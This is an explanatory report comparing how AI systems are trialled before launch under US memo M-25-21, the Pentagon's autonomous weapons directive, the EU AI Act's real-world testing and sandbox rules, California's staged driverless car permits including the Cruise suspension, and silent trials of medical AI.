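M-25-21 excludes national security systems, which under US law include systems for intelligence work, systems for commanding military forces, and equipment that is an integral part of a weapon. It still covers other Defense Department systems. If the department used high-impact AI to screen civilian job applicants, for example, it would have to test the system like any other agency. But the department does not have to list its individual uses of AI, so the public could not look up whether it had tested the system.

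For autonomous weapons, Vought refers agencies to Defense Department Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The 2023 version requires developers to verify the hardware and software, then test the whole system in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. The tests must give sufficient confidence that the weapon will work as expected and will stay within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or ask for further instructions. If the system later changes, for instance by learning from new data, it may have to be tested again.

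Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces receive them. At the second review, they check whether tests have shown the weapon to be reliable and effective in realistic conditions. This comes closer than anything in M-25-21 to requiring a system to pass a trial, because the weapon cannot enter service until officials above the programme's own managers are satisfied with the results. But these officials all belong to the Defense Department, and the directive sets no numerical standard. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review for urgent military need, and some weapons that defend bases or ships against sudden attack are exempt from it.

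The directive appears to have still been in force in mid-2026, though it faced some pressure. In June, Weaver (2026) reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* that the president had directed the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster. A month later, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the existing definitions needed an update because people could not agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

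The disagreement affects testing because the definition determines which systems go to senior review, much as "principal basis" determines which civilian systems need a test. Software that recommends targets for an officer to approve is not an autonomous weapon under the 2023 definition, so it needs no senior review, even if the officer approves nearly every recommendation.

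## Trials approved by a regulator: the EU AI Act

In the European Union, a developer needs approval from an outside authority to try a high-risk system on real cases, and the authority can stop the trial. M-25-21 gives nobody that power over a US agency's test. But the AI Act doesn't require such a trial. It requires only a test of some kind and a conformity assessment before launch, and most developers will carry out both themselves.

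Suppose that a company has built the fraud-flagging tool and wants to sell it to a benefits office in an EU country.

### What every developer must do

Article 9 requires the company to test the tool before launch against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has set in advance and that suit the tool's purpose. A metric is what the company measures, such as the share of sound claims that the tool flags. The Act does not define "probabilistic threshold", but one example would be requiring 95% confidence that this share is below 25%. Setting the threshold before testing stops the company from looking at the results and then choosing one that the tool meets.

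This is stricter than the US rule, which neither sets a threshold nor requires the agency to set one. A company that launched a tool after missing its own threshold would struggle to show that it had complied with Article 9, which also requires the remaining risk to be acceptable. But the company chooses the threshold and can choose an easy one. Article 15 partly makes up for this by requiring developers to state a system's accuracy in its instructions, so the benefits office can compare products.

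Under Article 10, the test data must be sufficiently representative for the tool's purpose. The file of old, investigated claims would probably fall short because it is so unlike the claims that arrive in an ordinary week. The company would need a sample of ordinary claims that someone had properly investigated. It could get one without a live trial, and under Article 9 a developer's tests may include real-world testing but do not have to.

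The next step is the conformity assessment, which the developer does alone under Article 43 for most uses in Annex III, including public benefits. The developer checks its quality management system, compares its technical documents with the Act's requirements, signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. No outsider has to see the test results before launch, although a market surveillance authority can demand them later.

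Developers of biometric systems need an outside assessor, called a notified body, unless they have followed official technical standards or specifications in full. Products such as medical devices go through the procedure in their own sector's law. If that procedure involves a notified body, the body can ask for more tests or run its own when the developer's are unconvincing. The Digital Omnibus clarifies that a manufacturer does not need a notified body merely because its product contains high-risk AI. The manufacturer can rely on official standards instead if the sector's law allows it and the manufacturer also applies standards or specifications covering the AI requirements.

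### Getting a trial approved

If the company wants to try the tool on live claims, it must follow Article 60 of the EU AI Act. It must first write a testing plan that describes the trial's objectives and methods, the places and people involved, its length, and how the company will monitor it. The Act's definition of the plan doesn't require a pass mark. The European Commission is supposed to specify the plan's contents in more detail but appears not to have done so yet, so early applicants have to guess how much detail an authority will want.

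The company sends the plan to the market surveillance authority in the country where the trial will take place. The authority must approve both the plan and the trial. If it does not answer within 30 days, the law treats them as approved, except in countries whose law does not recognise approval by silence. A company could therefore start a trial without an answer in one country but wait months for approval of the same plan in another. Approval does not replace any ethical review that other laws require.

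The 30-day rule protects developers from slow officials, but it could mean that nobody outside the company has read the plan when the first claimant enters the trial. The authority could still inspect or stop the trial later, but by then it would have lost the chance to ask for a better comparator or a safer way to handle flagged claims.

Next, the company registers the trial in an EU database and receives an identification number. The entry lists the company and the benefits office, describes the tool and summarises the plan. Under Article 71, only the authorities and the Commission can see the entry unless the company agrees to make it public. Trials in law enforcement, migration and border control go into a separate section that is never public. Developers register trials in critical infrastructure at national level.

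The company must also tell the benefits office everything relevant to the office's decision to take part, and the two must sign an agreement dividing their responsibilities. A company based outside the EU needs a legal representative in the EU.

### Consent

Everyone whose case is part of the trial must first give informed consent. Article 61 requires the company to explain the trial's nature and aims, any inconvenience, how long the person will be involved, and how to have the tool's output reversed or disregarded. The company must also tell people that they can refuse, or withdraw at any time without giving a reason, and give them a dated copy of the consent and the trial's identification number. Anyone who withdraws can have their personal data deleted immediately and permanently.

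These rules are familiar in medicine, where patients often hope to gain from a trial. They suit a fraud detector poorly, because the people it is meant to catch have good reason to refuse to take part. Suppose the trial covers 1,000 ordinary claims, of which 50 are seriously wrong. If 60% of people with sound claims agree to take part, but only 20% of those with bad ones do, the trial includes 570 sound claims and 10 bad ones. At its usual error rates, the tool flags 114 of the sound claims and eight of the bad ones. About one flag in 15 is then right, compared with one in six if everyone had taken part. The benefits office might therefore reject a tool that would have done much better in ordinary use.

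An analyst who knew about this problem would focus on the two error rates, which the refusals might not distort. But the company would have only ten cases from which to estimate how many bad claims the tool catches, and participants could still withdraw after learning that the tool had flagged them.

People who need the money may also be unable to consent freely. EU data protection law already treats consent given to a public authority as suspect because of the imbalance of power. Consent to a trial under the AI Act is legally separate from consent to the use of personal data, so the company also needs a legal basis for using the data. In a well-designed trial, someone other than the clerk deciding the claim would ask for consent, and claims would be processed at the same speed whether or not the person agreed.

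A silent trial may need consent too. The Act defines real-world testing as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or other simulated environment. Scoring live claims seems to fit that definition even if the clerks never see the scores. If so, the company would have to recruit claimants for a trial that could hardly affect them.

The Act makes one exception to the consent requirement, for law enforcement, if asking for consent would make the test impossible. For example, police who want to test software that picks out suspects in a crowd cannot ask everyone in the crowd first. Neither the test nor its outcome may have any negative effect on the people involved, and the police must delete those people's personal data afterwards. Stopping someone because of a match would clearly be a negative effect, so in practice the exception seems to allow only something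 close to a silent trial. It would probably not cover the benefits office, which is not a law enforcement authority, unless the office was acting on behalf of one.

### Oversight during the trial

Both the company and the benefits office must oversee the trial through people with suitable qualifications, training and authority. It must also be possible to reverse and disregard the tool's predictions, recommendations and decisions. This means the clerk must be able to cancel a flag, and a cancelled flag must not count against the claimant later.

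The Act requires that the tool's output be reversible, but the consequences can be harder to undo. If a flag delays a payment by three weeks and the claimant is evicted, cancelling the flag releases the money but does not reverse the eviction. The safest design would keep paying flagged claimants during the investigation and recover the money if the claim turns out to be wrong. Article 60 does not explicitly require this, but an authority reviewing the plan could insist on it. The Act also requires appropriate protection for people who are vulnerable because of age or disability, a group that would include many of the claimants here.

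A trial may last only as long as its objectives require, up to six months. The company can extend it by up to six more months if it notifies the authority beforehand and explains why. Whether that is long enough depends mostly on how often the outcome of interest occurs.

During the trial, the authority can demand information, check how the company is conducting the trial, and inspect without notice, remotely or on site. If a serious incident occurs, the company must report it and either fix the problem at once, suspend the trial until it has done so, or end the trial and recall the tool. Serious incidents include deaths, serious injuries, and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. A result like Amsterdam's, where the model wrongly flagged women more often than men, could qualify if it amounted to unlawful discrimination.

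Under Article 76, the authority can suspend a trial, end it or order changes if it learns of a serious incident or believes the company has broken the conditions. It must give reasons and explain how the company can challenge the decision.

The company remains liable for any damage under ordinary EU and national law. Article 60 does not create a compensation fund or require insurance, so a claimant who lost a home because of a mistaken flag might have to sue.

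When the trial ends, the company reports the final outcome to the authority. Even after a poor result, the company may complete its conformity assessment and launch the tool if it can argue that the tool meets the Act's requirements. But the authority would already know that the tool had performed badly, and could investigate as soon as it went on sale.

### Why a trial does not count as a launch

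The Act does not apply to most research and testing before launch. A company can test its tool on stored data in its own laboratory without telling anyone, as long as it obeys other laws. This exemption does not cover real-world testing (see the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, 2026). However, real-world testing does not count as placing a system on the market or putting it into service if the developer meets all the conditions of Article 57 or Article 60.

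Article 60 and the Act's outright bans apply to a real-world trial, but most of the requirements for high-risk systems do not. Otherwise, a company would have to declare that its tool met those requirements before it could collect real-world evidence on whether it did.

The trial keeps this status only while the company meets the conditions. If the company skipped the consent forms or let the trial run for 13 months, the trial would legally count as the launch of a tool without a CE mark. Once the high-risk rules apply, that could lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide turnover.

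### Inside a sandbox

The company could instead apply to a regulatory sandbox, where officials advise it throughout development. It would agree with the authority on a sandbox plan, which might include a trial on live claims or only legal guidance and laboratory tests. Under Article 57 of the EU AI Act, the aims of sandboxes include quicker market access, legal certainty and learning by regulators.

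A trial inside a sandbox must still meet nearly all the conditions of Article 60, including consent, even though the article's title refers to testing "outside" sandboxes. It was unclear whether a company therefore needed two separate plans until the Digital Omnibus made the testing plan part of the sandbox plan. The Act still does not specify whether a developer may test a system that is not high-risk, such as an ordinary chatbot, under the same arrangements outside a sandbox.

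| | Outside a sandbox | Inside a sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Developer writes it; authority approves it, in some countries by silence | Developer and authority agree it |
| Authority's role | Approves, inspects and can stop the trial | Also gives guidance throughout |
| Other regulators | No duty to involve them | Data protection authorities take part if the system uses personal data, and others where relevant |
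| Length | Six months, with one extension of up to six | Set in the plan; the authority can lift the six-month limit |
| Fines under the AI Act | Possible | None if the developer follows the plan and the guidance in good faith |
| Record at the end | Developer reports the outcome to the authority | Authority writes an exit report |
| What the public can see | The database entry, if the developer agrees | Annual reports or abstracts; the exit report only if both sides agree |

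Article 76 allows the sandbox authority to lift one other condition, the specific protection for people who are vulnerable because of age or disability. Closer supervision does not seem to make that protection unnecessary, and an authority that lifted it in a trial of disability claims would need a strong justification.

The protection from fines is limited under the AI Act itself, because most of the Act's duties begin only at launch, after the company has left the sandbox. It matters more under other laws. If a data protection authority has actively supervised the project and given guidance, the company will not be fined for breaking data protection law either. A court may not uphold that protection, however, since the Act also provides that it does not affect data protection law or the powers of those who enforce it.

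Article 59 may matter more to the benefits tool. It allows a sandbox project that serves a substantial public interest, in areas including public services, to reuse personal data lawfully collected for another purpose. The company must show that it needs the data to meet the high-risk requirements and that anonymous or synthetic data would not be enough. This could give the company access to the ordinary claims it needs for a representative test. But the processing must not lead to decisions affecting the people whose data is used. Article 59 could therefore support a test on stored data or perhaps a silent trial, but a live trial would need another legal basis.

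When a company leaves the sandbox, it receives an exit report and can ask for written proof of what it successfully completed. Notified bodies and market surveillance authorities must take both documents "positively into account" and speed up their own checks to a reasonable extent. The documents help less when the company assesses its own system, because there is no outside check before launch to speed up.

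According to the reasons given for the Commission's new sandbox regulation, reproduced in Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026), leaving a sandbox is not approval to launch and creates no legal presumption that the system complies with the Act. A vendor might still advertise its time in a sandbox as approval, and a benefits office with no AI specialists could easily believe it. The office should ask for the exit report, which the vendor is free to share even if it is unpublished.

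### The rules in late 2026

Article 60, which has applied since August, covers Annex III systems and certain regulated products, according to Digital Policy Alert. The European Union used the Digital Omnibus to extend the article to these products, which are covered by Section A of Annex I and include toys, lifts and medical devices. Manufacturers must still follow any rules on trials in their own sector's law, including those on clinical investigations of medical devices.

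Section B of the same annex covers products such as cars, aircraft, trains and, since the Omnibus, machinery. For these, Article 60a of the EU AI Act lets each member state decide whether to allow real-world testing under the new arrangements. A state that allows it must adopt a framework and notify the Commission before putting the framework into practice. The developer and the relevant authority must then agree a testing plan. Article 60a has no equivalent of the rule that treats 30 days' silence as approval.

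Article 60a carries over the rules on consent, oversight, time limits and liability, but drops the requirement that outputs can be reversed and disregarded. This was probably unavoidable, since nobody can reverse a machine's braking decision after a collision. The required frameworks must ensure a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, but each state will have to work out what should replace reversibility. Article 60a also drops the duty to register the trial in the EU database, for no obvious technical reason.

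The Omnibus moved the deadline for each member state to have at least one sandbox in operation, alone or with other states, from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2027. The Commission adopted common rules for sandboxes on 10 November 2026. Small companies and public authorities will normally take part for free, while others may have to pay the actual cost. Regulators will choose among applicants partly by how novel the system is and how much they could learn from it, so an ordinary fraud detector might not be admitted. The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, may open a further sandbox for systems it supervises directly, such as those a company has built on its own general-purpose model.

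EU governments are also encouraging sandboxes outside AI. In September the Commission proposed a non-binding recommendation on sandboxes in general. In *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, Divissenko (2026) sees this as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. Member states agreed on common principles on 4 December, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). Under those principles, a sandbox can include temporary exemptions from particular legal requirements, whereas the AI Act's sandboxes offer protection from fines.

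For the benefits tool, the duties to test against fixed thresholds and to assess conformity start only in December 2027. The European Union attributed the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. Missing or new authorities are also a problem for trials, which need an authority's approval.

Because of the gap in the dates, the company selling the benefits tool could launch it now without a trial or a conformity assessment, subject to data protection law and other existing rules. Running a trial first would involve more paperwork under the AI Act. The company would have to apply, wait up to 30 days or longer, and ask every claimant for consent. It might also dispute whether Article 60 binds it yet, because Article 6, which defines high-risk systems, is among the postponed provisions.

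### Trials so far

No results from an Article 60 trial appear to be public yet, unsurprisingly, since the article had been in force for only four months by early December 2026 and a trial can last six months. Some trials may already be under way, but outsiders would find them in the EU database only if the developers had agreed to publication.

Spain has the most experience with an AI sandbox. It launched a pilot in 2022, before the EU had agreed the Act, and a royal decree in 2023 opened the pilot to high-risk systems. The government selected 12 systems in 2025, and Spain's AI supervisory agency later published guides for developers based on the work. Companies and officials mainly used the pilot to practice complying with the Act, working out what its requirements would mean for real products. The pilot provides little evidence of whether the 12 systems worked well or how an authority would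 handle an Article 60 application.

Data protection authorities in France, Norway and Denmark have also run sandboxes, often for products that use AI. They advise participants on how to obey the law but cannot exempt them from it, which is why the French authority avoids the term "regulatory sandbox". Companies seem to value a regulator's advice enough to take part without any legal concession, which is encouraging for the AI Act's sandboxes. These programmes are poor evidence about live trials, however, because advice can be useful even if nobody tries the product on real cases.

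### Protection and burden

If Amsterdam's Smart Check had needed outside approval, an authority reviewing the plan for the live stage could have asked how the city would compare the model with its caseworkers, and could have refused approval until it had an answer. Applicants would have known about the trial and could have refused to take part. These safeguards don't depend on the goodwill of the people running the project, whereas almost everything under M-25-21 does.

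But consent would probably have made the results harder to interpret. The live sample was already small once split into groups, and refusals would have shrunk it further. If people from some groups had refused more often than others, the city would have had even more trouble explaining why the bias had reversed.

Critics who think the regime is too weak can point to approval by silence and to the secrecy of the results. The combination is worse than either alone, because journalists and claimants' groups cannot easily find out and complain if an overstretched authority lets a plan through unread. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) warns that some national authorities may have fewer resources than others, and that developers might choose the less stringent sandboxes. An official who has spent a year helping a company improve its tool may also find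 it hard to write a damning exit report.

Developers also have complaints. A company that wants to run the same trial in five countries needs approval in each, and some of those countries may not count a regulator's failure to reply as approval. The trial is voluntary, but the company bears full liability for it. If it skips the trial, it can move from laboratory tests to self-assessment and then to launch, and once the tool is in ordinary use, nobody has to ask the claimants for consent.

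The most serious problem with the design is that several of the strongest individual protections end after the short, supervised trial, when the tool starts to affect everyone. The Act requires other safeguards after launch, including human oversight and, for public bodies, an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights. But a claimant can no longer refuse to have the tool score their claim. A developer has good reason to avoid a trial if it expects refusals to spoil the results or fears what the trial might reveal.

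Dropping consent would be a poor solution for live trials, in which a mistaken flag can delay the money someone needs for rent. The case for relaxing it is stronger in silent trials, where the scores stay sealed and the main risk is to privacy. The Act already relaxes consent for the police, provided that the trial harms nobody and they delete the data afterwards. Under the same terms, a benefits office could test a fraud detector on a normal week's claims before its flags affected any claimant. Publishing the plan and outcome of every trial would also help, because developers with good results could show them to buyers, and buyers could ask other developers why they had none.

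## Permits in stages: driverless vehicles

Unlike M-25-21 and the EU AI Act, California bars a company from launching a driverless car until the company has completed trials on public roads and satisfied a regulator with the results. The company needs permits from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), first to test with a driver at the wheel, then to test with the driver's seat empty, and finally to deploy.

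California's DMV has licensed tests of autonomous vehicles since 2014. It could issue permits for driverless testing and public use from 2 April 2018, according to PropertyCasualty360's *California DMV approves driverless testing and public use rules for autonomous vehicles* (2018). It proposed a rewrite of the rules in April 2025, revised it twice after comments and adopted it on 28 April 2026. The new rules set minimum test distances.

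### The three permits

For a first permit, California DMV's *Order to Adopt* for testing requires a company to test the car in controlled conditions that resemble the roads it will use, and to conclude that the car is safe to take on the road. The company needs no road mileage at this stage. It does need $5 million of insurance or an equivalent guarantee, trained test drivers with clean records, and a description of its "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. It can then test on any public road in the state. In October 2026, 26 companies held this permit, according to California DMV (2026).

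Before it can test without a driver, the company must complete 50,000 miles in autonomous mode with a driver in the car. Those miles must cover the car's "operational design domain", meaning the roads, speeds, weather and hours the system is designed for. The company must also show how remote staff will monitor the car, tell local authorities where and when it will test, and give the emergency services a plan for dealing with a driverless car. The permit covers only the conditions named in the application.

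For deployment, the company needs another 50,000 miles, this time with the driver's seat empty. Trucks need 500,000 miles at each testing stage, and up to 400,000 of those miles can come from other states. California previously barred autonomous vehicles over 10,000 pounds, as Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains.

| | Testing with a driver | Driverless testing | Driverless deployment |
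|---|---|---|---|
| Road miles needed first (cars) | None | 50,000 with a driver | 50,000 without a driver |
| Operating area | Any public road in California | Conditions named in the permit | Conditions named in the permit |
| Regular reports | Monthly: miles, system failures, hard braking | Monthly: miles, stranded vehicles, hard braking | Quarterly: miles, stranded vehicles, system failures |
| Permit lasts | Two years | Two years | Until surrendered, suspended or revoked |
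| Usual notice of suspension | 15 days | 15 days | 30 days |

Companies must report crashes at every stage. The DMV can suspend any permit if it finds an unreasonable risk of injury, or if the company breaks the rules or ignores a request for information. It can act without notice when it finds an "imminent hazard", meaning someone is likely to suffer a severe injury before an investigation could finish. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* for deployment also allows immediate suspension of a deployment permit if the company has misrepresented safety information or if the driving system is under an open federal recall. The company can demand a hearing, but an immediate suspension stays in force while it waits.

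### What a company has to prove

The mileage requirement sets only a minimum amount of testing. The rules set no maximum number of crashes or stranded cars, and 50,000 miles, which an average American driver covers in about four years, is far too short a distance to show how often a car would kill someone. To deploy its cars, a company's testing must also "satisfy the department" that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk, so the DMV can refuse a company whose cars completed the miles but performed badly.

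Companies supply the data and certify that their cars are safe, and the DMV does not test the cars itself. California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) describes the use of safety cases as an approach that "preserves the self-certification model". Officials decide whether to believe the company, and they can ask for more information and consult outside experts.

The California DMV also gave up some of the evidence it had wanted. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that a company need only describe how its evidence supports the safety case, because the evidence itself may be "highly technical and voluminous". The department dropped a proposal that companies submit a modified safety case within ten business days of any material change, after manufacturers objected that "material" was unclear and that the paperwork would be a burden.

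That second concession matters because driving software changes often. A company needs fresh approval, and in most cases 25,000 more test miles, to add a new area, road type or vehicle model, to change its operating hours, or to raise the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour. It does not need either for new software. A company could therefore drive most of its test miles with one version and launch with another, even though the update might change the car's behaviour more than expanding into the next suburb would.

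### Permission to carry passengers

A robotaxi company also needs permits from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger services. The DMV's 2026 rules left these requirements unchanged, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Program Permits Issued* lists four kinds of permit: pilot and deployment, each with or without a driver. A company with a pilot permit can carry members of the public, but it needs a deployment permit to charge them. The commission considers matters that a driving test does not cover, such as how a company protects passengers who share a car with no driver to intervene. Because the commission and the DMV decide separately, a company with the DMV's approval to deploy may still be unable to charge for rides.

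### Waymo's route through the stages

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, took nine years to get from its first California test permits to paid driverless rides. *Google's self-driving cars and others get permits to drive in California* reports that the DMV issued permits for 29 test cars in September 2014, and that 25 of them went to Google.

In October 2018 Waymo became the first company permitted to test without a driver in California, initially in and around Mountain View. By then its annual reports to the DMV showed roughly 2.5 million test miles in the state, about 50 times the minimum that now applies. In September 2021 the DMV allowed Waymo to deploy cars with safety drivers. Hawkins reported in *Cruise gets the green light to give driverless rides to passengers* that Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, received at the same time a permit for cars without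 drivers.

From February 2022, the CPUC let Waymo charge for rides with a safety driver. That November, the DMV extended Waymo's deployment permit to driverless cars, and the CPUC let the company carry passengers in them for free. On 10 August 2023, the commission voted three to one to let both Waymo and Cruise charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. By the end of October, Waymo's cars had driven 7.14 million miles with nobody at the wheel, mostly in Phoenix, Arizona.

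Today's mileage minimums would hardly have slowed Waymo. They are more likely to affect a newcomer that wants to launch after a few months of testing.

### The suspension of Cruise

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and tried to pull the car over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

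Cruise met DMV officials the next day. According to the DMV, the company showed them a video that ended when the car first stopped, and nobody mentioned the dragging. The officials learned of it from another government agency and received the full video ten days after the meeting. Cruise replied that it had shown the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff had tried to play the full video but a poor internet connection had probably interfered. The firm also found that the staff had not pointed out the dragging, although more than 100 employees already knew about it.

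On 24 October the DMV immediately suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits. It found that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise kept its permit to test with a driver. The CPUC suspended Cruise's passenger service the same day. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled 950 cars, and its chief executive resigned. Cruise later paid $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge of filing a false report with federal regulators. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

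Cruise had passed every stage before the accident, so staging did not prevent it. A car could easily drive 100,000 test miles without a person getting trapped under it. The permits did let the DMV take the cars off the road quickly once it knew what had happened.

In August 2023, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet during the investigation, a milder step than a suspension, and Cruise agreed. The 2026 rules explicitly let the department impose such limits, and California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* lists restrictions on fleet size, location, speed and weather. Since July 2026, companies must also certify that their staff will answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds and that the companies will direct their cars away from an emergency within two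 minutes of an official's request.

The new rules only partly address what went wrong at the meeting. A safety case must now cover how the car responds after a crash, and the DMV can demand a full description of any incident, with video. But the example in the crash data rule is camera footage and sensor readings from the 30 seconds *before* a collision, and an official who asked for only that would have missed the dragging. The regulator still depends on companies to be candid, or on someone else to tell it what happened.

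### Disengagement reports

For years, the best-known figures from California's trials were counts of "disengagements", times when the test driver or the system ended automated driving. Journalists ranked companies by their miles per disengagement.

The 2021 figures show how misleading it could be to rank companies by disengagement rate. Cruise reported 21 disengagements in about 876,000 miles, or one every 41,700 miles. Waymo reported 292 in 2.3 million miles, or one every 8,000. Cruise looked five times better, but it lost its permits two years later. Waymo's rate had been one every 30,000 miles in 2020, and its software is unlikely to have become almost four times worse in a year. It had greatly expanded its testing in San Francisco, where driving is harder than in the suburbs.

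A company that tells its drivers to take over at the first sign of trouble may be running a safer trial than one that tells them to wait, but it reports more disengagements. Publishing a ranking based on disengagements therefore rewards companies for telling drivers to wait. Companies also had some freedom to decide which takeovers counted as disengagements.

The reports also leave out a lot of driving. Movemnt's *Autonomous vehicles logged 4 million test miles on California roads in 2024* notes that companies do not have to report testing in simulation, on private roads or in other states. The reports also excluded deployed cars, so a company's most mature system could disappear from the figures just as it began carrying the public. Changes in the yearly total are little guide to whether the cars became safer. The total fell from more than 9 million miles in 2023 to 4 million in 2024, then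 rose above 9 million again in the year to November 2025, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026).

The 2026 rules abolished disengagement reports, which the California DMV concluded "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies now report only takeovers in response to a malfunction that stops the system from driving reliably. They must report these even if a simulation suggests the car would have avoided a crash. The narrower rule should remove many routine takeovers from the count, but the company still has to decide whether a takeover was a response to a malfunction or a precaution.

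The definition of hard braking is less open to interpretation. A test car must generate a report if it slows by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 miles per hour) while braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for half a second or more. The rule does not cover deployed cars, and it applies only on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour. Many San Francisco streets have a limit of 25, so much of the city driving by robotaxis will produce no braking reports.

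### Texas and Britain

Texas has allowed driverless cars on its roads since 2017 without staged permits. At first, a company needed insurance, a recording device and a vehicle that could obey traffic law, but no special permit. A 2025 law, enforced since May 2026, requires a single authorisation for commercial driverless services. The company must certify that it meets the conditions and give the emergency services a plan, but it does not need a minimum test mileage or an earlier permit.

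Texas and California differed most on trucks. Aurora, a self-driving truck developer, began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in 2025, when California still prohibited testing heavy self-driving trucks even with a driver aboard. When Cruise's car dragged the pedestrian, Texas had no driverless permit to suspend, and Cruise stopped its cars there by choice. Under the 2025 law, Texas can suspend or revoke a company's authorisation, but it does not require the trials that California requires before a service launches.

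Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the main test comes at authorisation. Self-driving vehicles will have to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This standard is clearer than California's "unreasonable risk", but officials still have to work out how to measure it. The government expects the full system to be in place in the second half of 2027.

In the meantime, the Act allows permits for passenger services, and in June 2025 the government brought forward the planned start of small driverless taxi and bus pilots to spring 2026. A company needs the local licensing authority's consent to run a taxi-like service. These permits resemble the CPUC's more than the DMV's, because they replace ordinary taxi and bus licensing. They also allow a trial rather than a full launch. A company can seek full authorisation without having run a passenger pilot, though good results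 from one may help its case.

### Did the stages reduce harm?

The best evidence on driverless cars comes from Waymo and is very favourable. Kusano and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for the company, compared its crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. The first figure is based on few crashes, so the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 99%.

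Insurance data support the same conclusion and depend less on how a company classifies its own crashes. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, counted liability claims over 25.3 million miles. They found nine claims for property damage and two for injury, compared with an expected 78 and 26 for human drivers. Waymo's involvement in both studies is a reason for some caution, but modest errors in the human estimates could not explain differences this large.

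A car can do well on average and still fail in unusual conditions. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped at dark traffic lights and blocked streets. The cars could treat such a junction as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent remote staff requests for confirmation, and these arrived faster than staff could answer them. Testing a few cars at a time would probably not have revealed this problem. California now asks companies that report stranded vehicles whether several of their cars were blocking traffic close together.

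None of this shows that the permit stages made the cars safer. The studies compare Waymo with human drivers, but testing the effect of staging would require comparing it with similar companies that skipped the stages. Much of Waymo's mileage comes from Phoenix, and Arizona doesn't require staged permits. Waymo still moved gradually there, taking about three years to go from its first cars with an empty driver's seat to a driverless service open to the public. A careful company may stage its own launch whatever the law requires, and Cruise passed the legal stages but still failed badly.

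The more modest case for staged permits is that they limit how many people a new system can hurt before anyone has seen how it drives, and give a regulator data and the power to stop the rollout. Both benefits are plausible, but nobody has measured how many injuries they prevent.

Trucks may provide a better comparison. A company can now work through California's 500,000-mile stages while running driverless trucks in Texas under a single authorisation. Researchers could compare early crash rates in the two states, after allowing for differences in roads and traffic. They would still struggle to isolate the effect of the permits, because a company that found a fault in California would presumably fix it in its Texas trucks too.

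## Silent and clinical trials of medical AI

California's first permit for self-driving cars allows them on public roads with a driver ready to take over. A hospital can start more cautiously by running a silent trial on its current patients. Medicine also has older laws on testing new products on people, but most medical AI reaches the US market without such testing.

### How a silent trial runs

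Suppose a hospital wants a tool that predicts which patients will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in the next 12 hours. Engineers connect it to the live record system, so it receives blood pressure readings and laboratory results as staff enter them, with the usual delays, gaps and typing errors. The tool saves each prediction with a time stamp in a file that doctors and nurses cannot open.

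Twelve hours after each prediction, the patient's record shows whether sepsis developed. Analysts match predictions to outcomes and count the cases the tool caught, those it missed and the false alarms. They repeat the count by sex, age, ethnicity and ward, because a tool with good average results can still miss most cases in one group.

According to *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare*, the length of the trial depends on how common the outcome is and how far ahead the tool predicts. A hospital testing a tool that predicts death within six months has to wait six months after the last prediction to finish scoring. In the roadmap, the clinical team decides whether the results are good enough to start using the tool, so the hospital judges its own trial, much as a US agency does under M-25-21.

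*Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a silent trial at Great Ormond Street, a children's hospital in London, of a model that predicts how long heart patients will stay. The model made a prediction at each of 1,052 admissions between January and June 2024. The team hid the predictions from clinicians and scored them against the actual stays, month by month. Length of stay is unusually easy to score because the hospital records when every patient leaves, while many other tools need an expert to supply the right answer.

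### Results on live data

Some cancer drugs cause the immune system to attack healthy organs. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* reports a silent trial, run from May to July 2025, of a system that looks for this harm in clinical notes. The system read 884 notes and made 36 judgements about each, covering the severity, cause and certainty of six conditions, both current and past. The researchers compared its answers with those of human reviewers.

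The system had an F1 score of 0.76, lower than its score on stored notes. F1 combines the share of real cases found with the share of flags that are right, and a perfect score is 1. The researchers attribute the decline to changes in the mix of patients and in how clinicians wrote their notes. The system also scored lower on current events (0.72), which doctors can still treat, than on past ones (0.79). It matched the reviewers on severity in only 62% of notes, and severity helps doctors decide whether to stop the cancer drug.

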